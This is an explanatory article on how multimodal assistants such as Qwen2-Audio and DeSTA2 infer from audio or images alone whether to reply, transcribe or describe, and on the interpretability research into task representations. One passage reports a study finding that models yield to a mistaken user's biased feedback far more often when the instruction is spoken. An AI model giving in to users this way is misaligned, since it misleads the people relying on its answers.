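# How multimodal assistants infer their task when no prompt states it, and how they get it wrong

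## What does it mean for an assistant to infer its task from the input alone?

A multimodal assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, is a program built on a large language model that accepts speech, other sounds and images as well as text. People who type a request usually say what the assistant should do, but those who speak or send a photograph or audio file may not. The assistant then has to infer from the input itself whether to answer it, transcribe it, describe it or do something else with it.

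Consider a short recording in which someone types on a keyboard and then asks aloud, "What is this sound?" An assistant could respond with any of these:

- a reply: "This is the sound of a keyboard."
- a transcript: "What is this sound?"
- a sound description: "Typing on a keyboard, then one person speaking."

The recording and the reply come from the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024), in which Chu, Xu and colleagues expect their audio-language model (a language model that takes sound as well as text as input) to give that reply. But all three responses are accurate. A journalist working through an interview tape wants the question word for word, and an archivist cataloguing sound effects wants the description. The right response depends on what the sender wanted, and the recording contains only hints of that.

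### Modes, commands and content

A mode is the kind of task an assistant takes itself to be doing, such as replying, transcribing, describing or analysing. Mode selection means choosing a mode for a given input. The model, the developer, the user or a router (a component that sends each input to one of several models or settings) can make that choice. In conversational mode, the assistant treats the input as something said to it and answers, while in analytic mode it treats the input as material to transcribe, describe, classify or reason about.

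A mode error is a response that may be competent in itself but performs a different task from the one the user wanted. For example, a user might send a recording to find out what a noise in it is. If the assistant wrongly answers "That is rain on a window", it has made an ordinary mistake in the right mode. If it returns a flawless transcript instead, it has made a mode error, even though the transcript would receive full marks on a test that scored only accuracy.

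Both terms come from interface design, where a mode is a state of a system that determines how it interprets what the user does. Examples include Caps Lock and the two main states of the text editor vi, in which the same keystroke can either enter a letter or give a command. Mode errors in such systems happen when a person loses track of the current state. The state is still definite, and the person can look it up or change it with a key. An assistant that infers its mode may choose again at every input, and the user often learns of the choice only from the response.

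The vi example also shows the difference between command and content. The command is the part of an input that specifies what to do, and the content is the part to do it to. If the assistant should reply to the keyboard recording, the spoken question is the command and the typing noise is the content. If it should transcribe the recording, the spoken question is content, and the command comes from outside the recording, either from the product or from a setting the user chose earlier. An assistant therefore cannot separate command from content before choosing a mode, because each decision depends on the other.

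### How a multimodal model reads its input

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It passes the sequence of vectors through many layers and produces a probability for every possible next token. To handle sound or pictures, it must turn those into vectors too.

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as having three parts. An encoder, trained beforehand on sound or images, turns the raw signal into vectors. A small connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for text. The language model then reads everything as one sequence. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), for example, describes a model for text, sound, images and video whose audio encoder produces one vector for about every 160 milliseconds of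 sound. Its language model would receive a four-second version of the keyboard recording as about 25 vectors in time order, some for the typing and some for the question, with no separate channel for commands.

Some newer models have no encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts the sound wave into 40-millisecond windows, multiplies each one by a single matrix, and passes the result straight into the language model. Harwath and colleagues asked whether the early layers of such a model end up doing an encoder's work. They gave Gemma 1,000 recordings of speech, each with a neutral text and a plain image. Then they replaced the text with an instruction to transcribe the speech or to recognise the speaker's emotion, and measured how similar the sound vectors at each layer were to those from the neutral version, with 1 as the maximum. Similarity stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 of 48, then gradually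 fell. Gemma's usual layout puts the text before the sound, so the instruction could have affected the sound vectors from the first layer on, but it hardly did so in the first quarter of the network.

In a further test, on 1,142 questions that need both the picture and the sound, the researchers encoded text, image and sound in separate passes and joined them only at a chosen layer. Gemma's accuracy stayed near its normal 40.4% when the join came by about layer 12, and fell to the 25% expected from guessing as the join moved later. One difference in Inkling-Small, a second model without an encoder, was that its vectors for the sound barely changed with context until the last layer. Information from the other inputs seemed to collect in the tokens that mark where one kind of input ends and the next begins.

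Neither experiment measures mode selection, because the text stated the task in both. But if these models are typical, a model in the keyboard case encodes the sound in much the same way for every mode and then uses that encoding to select one, so the difference between answering and transcribing arises later in the network.

Training determines what the model then does with the sequence. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and at that stage the model just continues whatever it receives. In instruction tuning, they train it further on instructions paired with responses a person would want, so that it learns to carry out requests. After training, a developer can still steer the model with a system prompt, meaning standing instructions placed before the user's input, such as "Write down everything the user says."

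The training examples can favour a mode without naming it. The Qwen Team found that its model answered spoken queries less well than typed ones. To improve spoken dialogue, it took queries that existed in both forms and trained the model to respond to the spoken version as it had to the typed one. This plausibly also makes the model more likely to adopt conversational mode, since it learns to treat a spoken question like a typed one, which it would normally answer.

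### The inference as a probability

Bayes' rule gives a compact way to state what the assistant has to weigh:

P(mode | input) ∝ P(input | mode) × P(mode)

The left side is the probability that a user who sent this input wants this mode. P(input | mode) is how often people who want the mode send an input like this one. P(mode), the prior, is how likely a user is to want that mode before we see the input. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we get the probabilities by multiplying the two terms for each mode and scaling the results to add up to 1.

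This example uses invented numbers and allows only two modes, replying and taking dictation. Suppose spoken questions make up 50% of inputs meant to get a reply and 10% of inputs meant as dictation, since people sometimes dictate questions. A general assistant and a dictation app each receive 1,000 inputs.

| | General assistant | Dictation app |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that want a reply | 900 | 50 |
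| Spoken questions among them | 450 | 25 |
| Inputs that are dictation | 100 | 950 |
| Spoken questions among them | 10 | 95 |
| Probability that a spoken question wants a reply | 450 / 460 = 98% | 25 / 120 = 21% |

The sound is the same in both columns and provides the same evidence: a spoken question is five times as common among people who want a reply as among people who want a transcript. Only the prior differs, and it changes which mode is the better guess, so the same sound should be handled differently in different products. With these numbers, replying is the better guess when more than one in six inputs come from people who want a reply, and transcribing is the better guess below that.

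Two sorts of mode error follow from the table. If the general assistant's model runs in the dictation app without being told so, it will still treat nine inputs in ten as requests for a reply. It will answer all 120 spoken questions, and 95 of those answers will be mode errors. A line in the system prompt identifying the app could prevent most of these errors by correcting the prior. The remaining errors are harder to remove, because even a model with the correct prior will transcribe all 120 questions, including the 25 from people who wanted an answer. Better speech recognition would not help, since nothing in the example distinguishes those 25 questions from the other 95. Real recordings carry further clues, such as tone of voice or what the person said a moment before, but each clue helps only to the extent that it is more common under one mode than another.

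An explicit instruction is the extreme case of such a clue. Suppose a user of the general assistant types "write this down" next to the recording, and those words are 1,000 times as common among people who want a transcript as among those who want a reply. If we treat the words and the sound as independent evidence, the probability that the user wants a reply drops from 98% to about 4%. The problem rarely comes up with typed requests because a clear command outweighs the prior, which matters much more when there is no command.

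Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a formal account of how a language model could come to make this kind of inference. Their subject is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. After reading that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, the language model GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody has told it that the task is to give nationalities. Xie and colleagues trace this to the text that models learn from. Each document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, which governs what tends to follow what. A model that predicts the next word well has to infer the concept from the words so far, and its prediction is then an average over concepts:

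P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts (the paper uses an integral). The same formula describes the keyboard case if modes replace concepts. The model doesn't have to select one mode in advance, because its next-word prediction combines the predictions for every mode, weighted by how probable each mode is.

Xie and colleagues prove that such a model settles on the right concept as the number of examples grows. In the proof, the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one is roughly its prior times e^(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. This ratio measures how much worse the wrong concept explains the examples. If the concepts differ enough, r is negative, so e^(n·r) shrinks towards zero as n grows and the prior stops mattering. They also trained two kinds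 of neural network on a small artificial data set with this structure. Both learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

The proof assumes that hidden Markov models (simple random processes that step between unseen states) generate the documents, and it covers only prompts with many examples. An assistant that receives one recording has no examples to outweigh the prior. The theorem therefore supports the form of the account but doesn't establish whether it holds for that assistant.

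Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning in real language models is Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing prior beliefs from language models for use in statistics, cites work on both sides and therefore tests the question task by task. It is safer to treat the formula as a statement of what a good guess must take into account than as a description of what happens inside any particular model.

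### What people want when they upload an image

Photographs raise the same problem as recordings. *Intent Lenses* (2026) describes a system that infers from a photo alone why its owner took it. A vision-language model (a language model that takes images as well as text as input) extracts the visible text and describes the picture. A language model then reasons about the type of material, how dense it is, why someone would have captured it and how they might use it later, and writes a short statement of the likely intent. The designers made this inference easier by fixing the system's overall task, which is to turn photos into notes for later study. A general assistant has no such limit, so its prior has to cover everything people do with pictures.

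*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how wide that spread is. The researchers took a random sample of Microsoft Copilot conversations from August and September 2024, excluding business and educational accounts, and kept the 42,617 sessions in which the user uploaded at least one image. They did not look at the images, to protect privacy. The model gpt-4o-mini wrote two summaries of each session, each at most 50 words long, one of the user's goal and one of what the assistant had to do with the image. The same model used 10,000 of the sessions to make a list of ten capabilities that the tasks required, then gave every session a main capability and, where it applied, a secondary one.

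| Capability | Count | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 12,095 | Count the items in a product display |
| Knowledge | 7,226 | Explain the themes of a quotation |
| Reading and extracting text | 7,136 | Pull the names out of a scanned list |
| Writing | 3,072 | Translate a menu |
| Reasoning | 2,653 | Work out cause and effect in a diagram |
| Data analysis | 1,510 | Compare sales in two graphs |
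| Writing code | 1,328 | Fix the errors in a piece of code |
| Document processing | 654 | Extract tables from a contract |
| Creating and editing images | 617 | Remove a photo's background |
| Spatial awareness | 481 | Check how roads line up on a map |

The counts support only a rough ranking. They add up to 36,772, which is less than the number of sessions, and an appendix to the paper gives different totals, although Ye and colleagues describe both sets as counting main and secondary labels together. In both sets, recognition and knowledge lead and spatial awareness comes last, but reading text falls from third place to seventh. The labels themselves are more reliable than the counts. On 200 sessions, gpt-4o-mini's labels agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with each other.

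A capability is an ability that a task draws on, which is different from a mode. In 74% of the sessions, the task drew on more than one capability. The most frequent pair, knowledge with writing, accounted for 8.4% of sessions, and recognition with reasoning accounted for 8.1%. For example, someone who uploads a circuit diagram and wants its input impedance needs the assistant to recognise the components and then calculate. An assistant that only names the components, even correctly, has missed the task.

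Some images in the sessions are ambiguous in the same way as the keyboard recording. Among tasks that combine reading text with recognition, some users wanted the text extracted from an image, and others wanted answers to the multiple-choice questions on a scanned exam. A user who uploads a photographed exam could want either, just as a user who records a spoken question could want a transcript or a reply. Images of text like these are probably common. Two annotators judged 200 sessions and found that only 30% of the tasks needed the image; users could reasonably have presented the rest in text alone. Ye and colleagues suggest that people often upload a screenshot of code or a table to avoid typing it.

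The data are more than two years old, from soon after Copilot became able to handle images, and habits may have changed since. Habits also differ between products. In a comparison set of 23,413 ChatGPT sessions from November 2024 and January 2025, creating and editing images were the most common uses, partly because the set does not separate images people uploaded from those ChatGPT made.

The larger limit for mode selection is that these sessions include whatever the users typed. The study shows the range of tasks an image can come with, but not how often an image comes with no stated task. Designers also cannot use the counts as the prior for images sent without text. People who send only a picture may want different things from people who explain their request, partly because some of them think the picture makes the request obvious.

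## How are models trained to change mode without a switch?

Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI released in 2022, uses task tokens, which are reserved symbols that specify the task, so it doesn't have to infer it. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) wanted one model to transcribe speech, translate it into English, identify the language and detect whether anyone was speaking. The same recording allows all of these, so they reasoned that "some form of task specification is necessary". Whisper's output starts with a token for the language, or one for the absence of speech. Next comes a token for transcription or translation, then one that turns off timestamps if the user doesn't want them, and then the text.

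The model could have inferred little about its task from the sound alone. The training data included 117,000 hours of non-English speech with transcripts and 125,000 hours with English translations. If the split was similar in every language, a model given a Korean sentence without a task token should have assigned translation a probability of about 52%.

*Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), from Alibaba's Qwen group, extended the method to more than 30 tasks, including describing sounds, recognising emotions and identifying instruments. Mixing so many data sets causes interference, because each one labels its recordings differently. One might label a clip of barking "dog" while another gives a full sentence, and without a signal for which kind of label is required, the model is trained on contradictory examples. The team therefore put a series of tags before each answer. The first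 separated tasks that need the exact words, such as transcription and translation, from all other analysis. Later tags gave the language of the recording, one of five task types (transcribe, translate, caption, analyse or answer a question), the output language and whether to add timestamps.

All five task types belong to analytic mode, and no tag told the model to answer the person speaking. For question answering, the question came as text after the tag. Chu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for chat on 20,000 instruction examples. In their printed example of this format, the user still supplies a recording and types "what does the speaker say?"

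### How Qwen2-Audio learned two modes

Qwen2-Audio, the July 2024 successor, had no tags and could hold a spoken conversation. Chu and colleagues trained it in three stages.

In pre-training, written prompts replaced the tags. The model received a recording and a prompt, and learned to predict each token of the correct output from the recording and the text so far. A model must learn the meaning of an arbitrary tag from scratch, but a language model has already learned what "transcribe" means and may handle wordings it has never seen. Chu and colleagues report that prompts improved both generalisation and instruction following, but they publish no comparison with a tagged version. A written prompt still states the task, so the model did not yet have to work without a switch.

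That came with the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, a form of instruction tuning. Chu and colleagues defined two modes, audio analysis and voice chat, which roughly match analytic and conversational mode, and trained the model on both together. They stress the quality and complexity of the examples but do not report what share belonged to each mode. That share would influence which mode the model favours when an input is unclear.

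The third stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input. Annotators mark one response as good and the other as bad, and training minimises this loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β log( P(y_w | x) / P_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( P(y_l | x) / P_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

- x is the input, including the recording.
- y_w is the good response and y_l the bad one.
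- P is the probability that the model in training gives to a response.
- P_ref is the probability from a reference copy, which starts out identical to the model.
- β is a constant that sets how much a given change in these probabilities counts.
- σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs.

Suppose an annotator prefers the reply "This is the sound of a keyboard" to the transcript "What is this sound?" At first the model and its copy give each response the same probability, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the reply and halves that of the transcript, the loss falls to about 0.63 when β is 0.1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to reply to recordings like this one, and less likely to transcribe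 them.

The formula has no term for mode, so DPO teaches mode selection only if some pairs differ in mode, as in this invented case. Chu and colleagues say that the stage improved factuality and "adherence to desired behavior", which could include the choice of mode, but they do not describe any such pairs. If they did use some, the annotators would have had to decide what an unclear recording called for. The model would have learned the annotators' idea of a typical user, which may not fit a dictation app.

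Chu and colleagues say that after this training, users do not have to choose between the modes or use a system prompt to switch. They also say the model can pick out a spoken command from a recording that contains other sounds and several people talking.

### The presence of text as a cue

A model could often meet the first of these claims without working out what the user wants. In the code that Qwen published with the model, the voice chat example contains only recordings. The audio analysis example contains recordings with typed questions, such as "What's that sound?" after the sound of breaking glass. It also has a generic system prompt that names no mode. Qwen explains that developers can switch modes just by changing the user's input.

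A model can tell these examples apart without understanding who is speaking to whom. It only needs to follow the typed text if there is any, treating the recording as content, and otherwise treat the speech as a command.

If the training data followed the same pattern, the absence of text would be a very strong cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of the analysis examples included text and 99% of the voice chat examples did not. An input would then be 99 times as likely to lack text in voice chat as in analysis. Even in a product where nine in ten users want analysis, the odds for an input without text would be 11 to 1 in favour of a reply. A model that relied on this cue would appear to understand the user's intent, but if someone sent an interview recording without a note, it would reply to the recording instead of analysing it.

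The real proportions are unknown, and they may be less extreme. Chu and colleagues say that users can give instructions for audio analysis by voice as well as by text, so the training data may include analysis examples without text instructions. Qwen's voice chat example contains something close to this. Judging by its file name, the first recording seems to be a request to guess the speaker's age and gender, and the model answers, "Yes, the speaker is female and in her twenties." The model is replying to a spoken request, but the request is to analyse a voice, and the reply describes the user in the third person.

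The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), about a later model for text, images, sound and video, gives a format example that follows the rule exactly. In the first half, two people talk in a video, the user types a question about what they are saying, and the correct response reports their words. In the second half, a person in a video says, "Please describe the person in front of you," and the correct response is a description of the person. Speech is content in the first case, where there is text, and a command in the second, where there is none. But the people in the first video are also talking to each other, while the person in the second is making a request. A model could learn from either difference, and two examples aren't enough to tell which one it uses.

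The two explanations predict different behaviour on other inputs. If someone sends a recording of two friends chatting and types nothing, a model that relies on the rule will join in, while one that recognises that the friends are talking to each other should transcribe, summarise or ask what the user wants. If someone asks a question aloud and types only "recorded on my phone", a model that relies on the rule will treat the question as content, although the user probably wants an answer.

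A command inside a longer recording is harder still. In a recorded meeting, for example, one participant might tell a colleague, "Summarise that for me," and the owner of the phone might later say the same words to the assistant. There is no text in either case, so the rule does not help. The model has to use the wording, the order of events, the voices and perhaps the distance from the microphone. Chu and colleagues give selected examples, which show that the model can do this at least sometimes.

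Indirect evidence suggests that models handle spoken and typed instructions differently. *Hearing is Believing* (2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user who is wrong. The researchers changed the instruction before a spoken question from text to synthetic speech and left the question unchanged. On mathematics problems with strongly biased feedback, the score for being misled rose from 40.50 to 79.59 for Qwen2-Audio, from 3.23 to 14.02 for Qwen2.5-Omni, and from 2.19 to 14.43 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini. These results show that the same instruction can have a different effect when it arrives as sound, though they don't measure mode selection.

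### What the tests of Qwen2-Audio measured

Chu and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on 13 data sets. They report its word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. They also report translation scores, accuracy in recognising emotions and vocal sounds, and results on the chat part of AIR-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about recordings. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to these questions from 0 to 10, and Qwen2-Audio scored 7.18 for speech, 6.99 for sounds, 6.79 for music and 6.77 for mixtures. None of these figures measures how often the model chose the right mode when the input did not state which to use.

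When the task is fixed in advance, the scores still give some information about mode errors. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings, the model's WER was 1.6% on the easier test set. Since a reply in place of a transcript would get almost every word wrong, replies can have replaced transcripts for at most about 1.6% of the speech, measured in words. However, audiobook passages seldom contain requests to the listener, so they are unlikely to trigger replies. On AIR-Bench, a low grade could come from a mode error, a misheard word or a poor explanation, and the average does not separate them.

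*Developing Instruction-Following Speech Language Model Without Speech Instruction-Tuning Data* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a case in which Qwen2-Audio made a mode error despite a typed question. A cheerful speaker says, "Thank you for calling. Goodbye." The prompt asked for the speaker's emotion in capital letters, but Qwen2-Audio returned the speaker's words in capital letters, following the format instruction while performing a different task. When the prompt told it to analyse the audio before answering the same question, it answered "Happy", so it could recognise the emotion. This is a single example from researchers presenting a rival model, and it doesn't show how frequent such errors are.

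### What Qwen's later models do

Qwen still uses prompts rather than tags. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni used a single prompt for each task. A model can learn to recognise a fixed sentence as a whole, so the sentence works much like a tag. The Qwen Team therefore varied the wording for Qwen3-Omni, hoping to improve generalisation and instruction following. It did the same for Qwen3.5-Omni in April 2026 and for its successor in September, as *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes.

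The interference that led to tags in 2023 is still a concern. The Qwen3.8-Omni team first trained separate specialist models for areas such as coding, images and sound, then used their outputs to train one general model. The team says this causes less interference than fine-tuning directly on the mixed data. Using specialists keeps conflicting examples apart during training, as tags once did, but the finished model has no tag and must infer from the input which specialist to imitate.

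Later training stages favour replying to speech, as with the paired spoken and typed queries for Qwen3.5-Omni described earlier. The final stage for Qwen3.8-Omni was reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring responses more likely. To improve answers, its rewards favour natural responses to spoken queries and consistent behaviour across input types. In December 2025, Qwen (2025) announced that an update to Qwen3-Omni had effectively resolved an "intelligence drop" in casual spoken use, yet the reports on both later models still describe spoken queries as harder than typed ones. Qwen3.5-Omni also tries to recognise whether a speaker intends to take a turn, so that it doesn't stop talking at every sound. This works against a habit of answering all speech, but the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* mentions it as a way to handle interruptions, which is narrower than deciding what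 a whole recording is for.

Qwen has also kept some switches outside the model. It released Qwen3-Omni in several versions, one of which, the Captioner, describes any recording it receives, so a developer selects the mode by choosing that version. For the general version, Qwen (2025) recommends a long system prompt when the user asks a question aloud in a video. One of its instructions is "do not directly describe the video content", which suggests that the model sometimes did so when it should have answered. For the version that reasons at length, Qwen advises adding a typed instruction in every round to clarify the user's intent. The claim made for Qwen2-Audio, that no system prompt is needed, therefore does not hold for every use of its successors.

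The standard tests would not reveal whether these models rely on the presence of text to choose a mode. For transcription, Qwen tested Qwen3-Omni with typed prompts such as "Transcribe the English audio into text." For conversation, it used VoiceBench, a set of spoken queries that call for an answer. A model could choose the right mode in both tests by following a text prompt when there is one and answering the speech otherwise. Qwen3.5-Omni's test for live video has the same weakness, because the audio always serves as the query.

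### Training on a single prompt

Lu and colleagues instead trained their model DeSTA2 with only one prompt, "What can you hear from the audio?" This could produce a model that can only describe recordings, but they avoided that by letting the language model inside DeSTA2 write its own training answers.

They turned each recording into a line of text containing the spoken words and details such as the speaker's gender, accent and emotion. They gave this line and the prompt to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, which answered freely, for example by saying that it could hear a woman say in a happy tone that the food was good. They then replaced the line with Whisper's transcript and a set of vectors computed from the sound, and trained the system to give the same answer. Training changed only the adapter, the small connector between Whisper and Llama 3. The data set had about 155 hours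 of audio.

Because Llama 3 had written the answers itself, the adapter only had to supply what the text line had supplied before, without teaching the model a new style or task. Llama 3 kept its ability to follow other instructions. To test whether the source of the answers mattered, Lu and colleagues trained comparison models on other answers made from the same information. They evaluated all the models on Dynamic-SUPERB, which has 48 speech classification tasks with written instructions.

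| What the model learned to produce | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captions that Llama 3 wrote under a special system prompt | 7.24% |
| The text line with the words and speaker details | 33.13% |
| Answers to three questions per recording, written by a larger Llama 3 | 50.33% |
| Answer to one question per recording, written by a larger Llama 3 | 50.56% |
| Llama 3's free answers to the single prompt (DeSTA2) | 56.78% |

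The models in the first two rows tended to ignore the instruction and produce only captions or transcripts. A caption does not answer a question about the speaker's emotion, for example, so mode errors probably explain much of their low accuracy, rather than a failure to perceive the audio. The same Llama 3 wrote the descriptions for the first and last rows, but the system prompt changed what it wrote. Training on the first set of descriptions was enough to make the first model caption almost everything.

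DeSTA2 also did better than Qwen2-Audio on Dynamic-SUPERB, where Qwen2-Audio scored 51.69%, and about the same on the speech part of AIR-Bench, where DeSTA2 scored 7.16 and Qwen2-Audio 7.18. A simpler system, in which specialised models describe the recording in text and Llama 3 reads the description, did slightly better than both, scoring 58.31% and 7.32 on the same tests. The successor, *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025), is also trained on answers that the model generates itself.

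Qwen3.5-Omni's training on spoken queries similarly uses answers written by a language model, but the language model is given different input. If it is given only the speaker's words, it answers them, and the finished system learns to reply to speech. DeSTA2's prompt presents the speech as something to describe, and Lu and colleagues chose it partly to stop the model from responding to the spoken words alone. DeSTA2 is therefore flexible when a user types an instruction, but it was never trained on recordings that arrive without one.

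The failed versions also hint at which part of a model can hold a task. If Lu and colleagues kept Llama 3 frozen in these versions, as they did in DeSTA2, the captioning habit must have come from the adapter, which learned to produce sound vectors that lead Llama 3 to write a caption whatever the instruction.

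## What inside a model represents the task it has inferred?

Unlike the failed versions of DeSTA2, a model that can transcribe, translate and answer on request must have an internal state that differs between those tasks, even when the recording is the same. To find that difference, researchers change the internal state partway through a run, without changing the input, and check whether the model switches tasks.

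### Task vectors

A token's activation at a given layer is the vector the model holds for that token after that layer. Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, Italy: Rome, France:", the model predicts the next word from the activation at the last colon, so the information that the task is to name a capital has to reach that position.

A task vector is an activation from such a position that makes the model perform the task when researchers copy it into another run. They call the procedure patching, and it has three steps:

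1. Give the model some examples and save the activation at the last colon after a chosen layer.
2. Give it a new input, such as "Japan:", without examples or an instruction.
3. When the second run reaches the same layer, replace the activation at the colon with the saved one and let the model continue.

The later layers can still attend to the word "Japan". If the model answers "Tokyo", the saved vector must have carried the task, because nothing else in the second run specified it.

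In text models, one vector can replace much of a prompt, though it seems to represent some tasks better than others. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), using a task vector when the prompt contained no examples raised accuracy from 7% to 63% on tasks that test knowledge and from 14% to 85% on algorithmic tasks, but only from 10% to 42% on a group of one-to-one mappings.

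### From text examples to pictures

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a task vector from one kind of input works on another. They built six tasks that they could present in words or pictures, such as naming a country's capital or the term for an animal's young. In the capital task, a text example pairs a country's name with its capital, while an image can show the country's flag. They took a vector from five text examples and patched it into a run in which the model received only a picture. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks, with 100 test items in each.

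| What the model received with the picture | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Five text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Five image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| A vector from five image examples | – | 20% | 31% |
| A vector from five text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |

LLaVA-v1.5 cannot learn from image examples, so it has no scores for them. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%.

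The same text examples worked much better as a vector than as a prompt, although the prompt contained all the information used to make the vector. When the prompted models failed, they often captioned the picture or repeated the input. A caption is a mode error here, since the examples called for a capital or a colour. These models read from left to right, so they had already formed a task vector from the text examples before they processed the picture, but they had trouble applying it to the picture without patching. A model can therefore represent the right task and still perform a different one, though the accuracy figures don't separate captions from wrong capitals.

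The advantage was smaller on ordinary photographs. Luo and colleagues withheld questions such as "What color is the man's shirt?" and left the model to infer each one from descriptions paired with answers. With Idefics2, the vector scored 69% and the prompt 63%.

Transfer in the other direction, from image examples to text queries, was weaker. On Idefics2, a vector from text examples scored 65% on text queries, and one from image examples scored 42%. Text and images share a representation of the task, but image examples convey it less clearly. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples add a recognition step, since a model that can't identify a flag won't learn much from seeing it next to "Euro".

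Much of the task representation seems to predate the model's ability to process images. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 each started as a text-only language model and were then trained further on images. Given the same text examples, the text-only and vision versions produced task vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and mismatched pairs averaged 0.58. On image queries, vectors from the text-only versions worked slightly better than the vision models' own, with accuracy of 37% against 32% for LLaVA-v1.5 and 52% against 51% for Idefics2. That makes sense for naming capitals, which a model can learn from text. It is less clear whether the same is true of describing a photograph or transcribing speech, which a text-only model never had to do.

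Luo and colleagues also followed the activation at the last colon through the layers of Idefics2. At each layer, they decoded the activation into a word, using the step that the model normally applies only after the last layer. In roughly the first half of the layers, the result was just the colon. In the next 40%, it was a word related to the task, such as "headquarters" for capitals or "species" for Latin names. The answer appeared only in the last tenth. This agrees with Harwath and colleagues' finding that an instruction hardly affected the sound vectors in the first quarter of Gemma's network.

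Another experiment comes closer to measuring mode selection, because Luo and colleagues scored which task the model attempted, whether or not its answer was right. They gave the model a prompt containing one task and patched in a vector from an instruction for another. For example, the prompt might ask what colour an umbrella is, and the instruction might be to read a sign. They compared patching with putting the new instruction in the system prompt. GPT-4o judged whether each answer attempted the new task, and answers that attempted both tasks also counted.

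| Kind of conflict | Original prompt only | New task in system prompt | New task as a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions about the picture | 10% | 9% | 36% |
| Two output formats | 15% | 49% | 59% |
| Two creative tasks | 8% | 6% | 65% |
| Two questions needing outside knowledge | 15% | 15% | 42% |

Changing one activation could therefore make the model perform a different task from the one requested in writing, but when both tasks were questions about the picture, this failed in nearly two thirds of cases. The experiment specified both tasks explicitly, so it shows that the activation can influence which task the model performs, but not which task it would perform without instructions.

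*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extends the method to tasks that depend on the layout of a picture. It extracts vectors for relations such as "above" and "right of" from the language layers of two vision-language models, OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL.

### Do instructions and examples produce the same representation?

An instruction, examples or the input alone can determine which task a model performs. If all three produced the same internal state for a given task, researchers could identify the state for transcription by instructing the model to transcribe, then look for that state when the model receives a recording without instructions.

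Luo and colleagues think instructions and examples lead to similar vectors. On Idefics2, a vector from one written instruction worked about as well as a vector from five text examples, and it often decoded to similar words, such as "species" for Latin names and "baby" for an animal's young. The instruction vector kept most of its effect when the instruction contained typing errors. But each task had only one instruction, and the vector from the currency instruction decoded mostly to meaningless symbols. Averaging the two types of vector also improved on the example vector alone by 18%, which suggests that they contain partly different information.

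Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads in text models and reached the opposite conclusion in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the token's vector. A layer has dozens of heads, each of which weights the tokens differently.

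The researchers used about 50 simple tasks. To find the heads that matter for a task, they recorded each head's average output when the model performed it correctly. They then gave the model an uninformative prompt, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did this once with examples and once with instructions, selected the top 20 heads each time, and added up the heads' outputs to form what they call a function vector.

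Instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they came mostly from different attention heads than the example vectors. Examples and instructions shared 7 of the top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding both an instruction vector and an example vector usually helped more than adding one. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain came from the stronger intervention.

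Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested whether a text model uses separate heads to infer a task from instructions and from examples. They trained a gate between 0 and 1 for each head so that the model could still do five tasks when given one kind of prompt but failed when given the other, then tested the gates on a sixth task. With singular and plural nouns as the sixth task, gates trained against instructions reduced accuracy on instructed prompts from 98% to 0%, while accuracy from examples fell only to 92%. Gates trained against examples were less selective, reducing accuracy from examples to 0% but also accuracy on instructions from 98% to 21%.

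The results can be partly reconciled. Luo and colleagues compare the activation that the heads jointly produce, while Davidson and colleagues compare the heads themselves, and different heads could write similar information to the same place. Davidson and colleagues also found that, in the few heads used for both instructions and examples, the outputs for the two were more similar in later layers, which fits this explanation. They note that their method may have missed a common representation.

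A mode detector built from instructions may therefore fail when there are none. If a model infers from a recording alone that it should transcribe, it may use different heads, and the detector might find nothing even though the model is about to transcribe.

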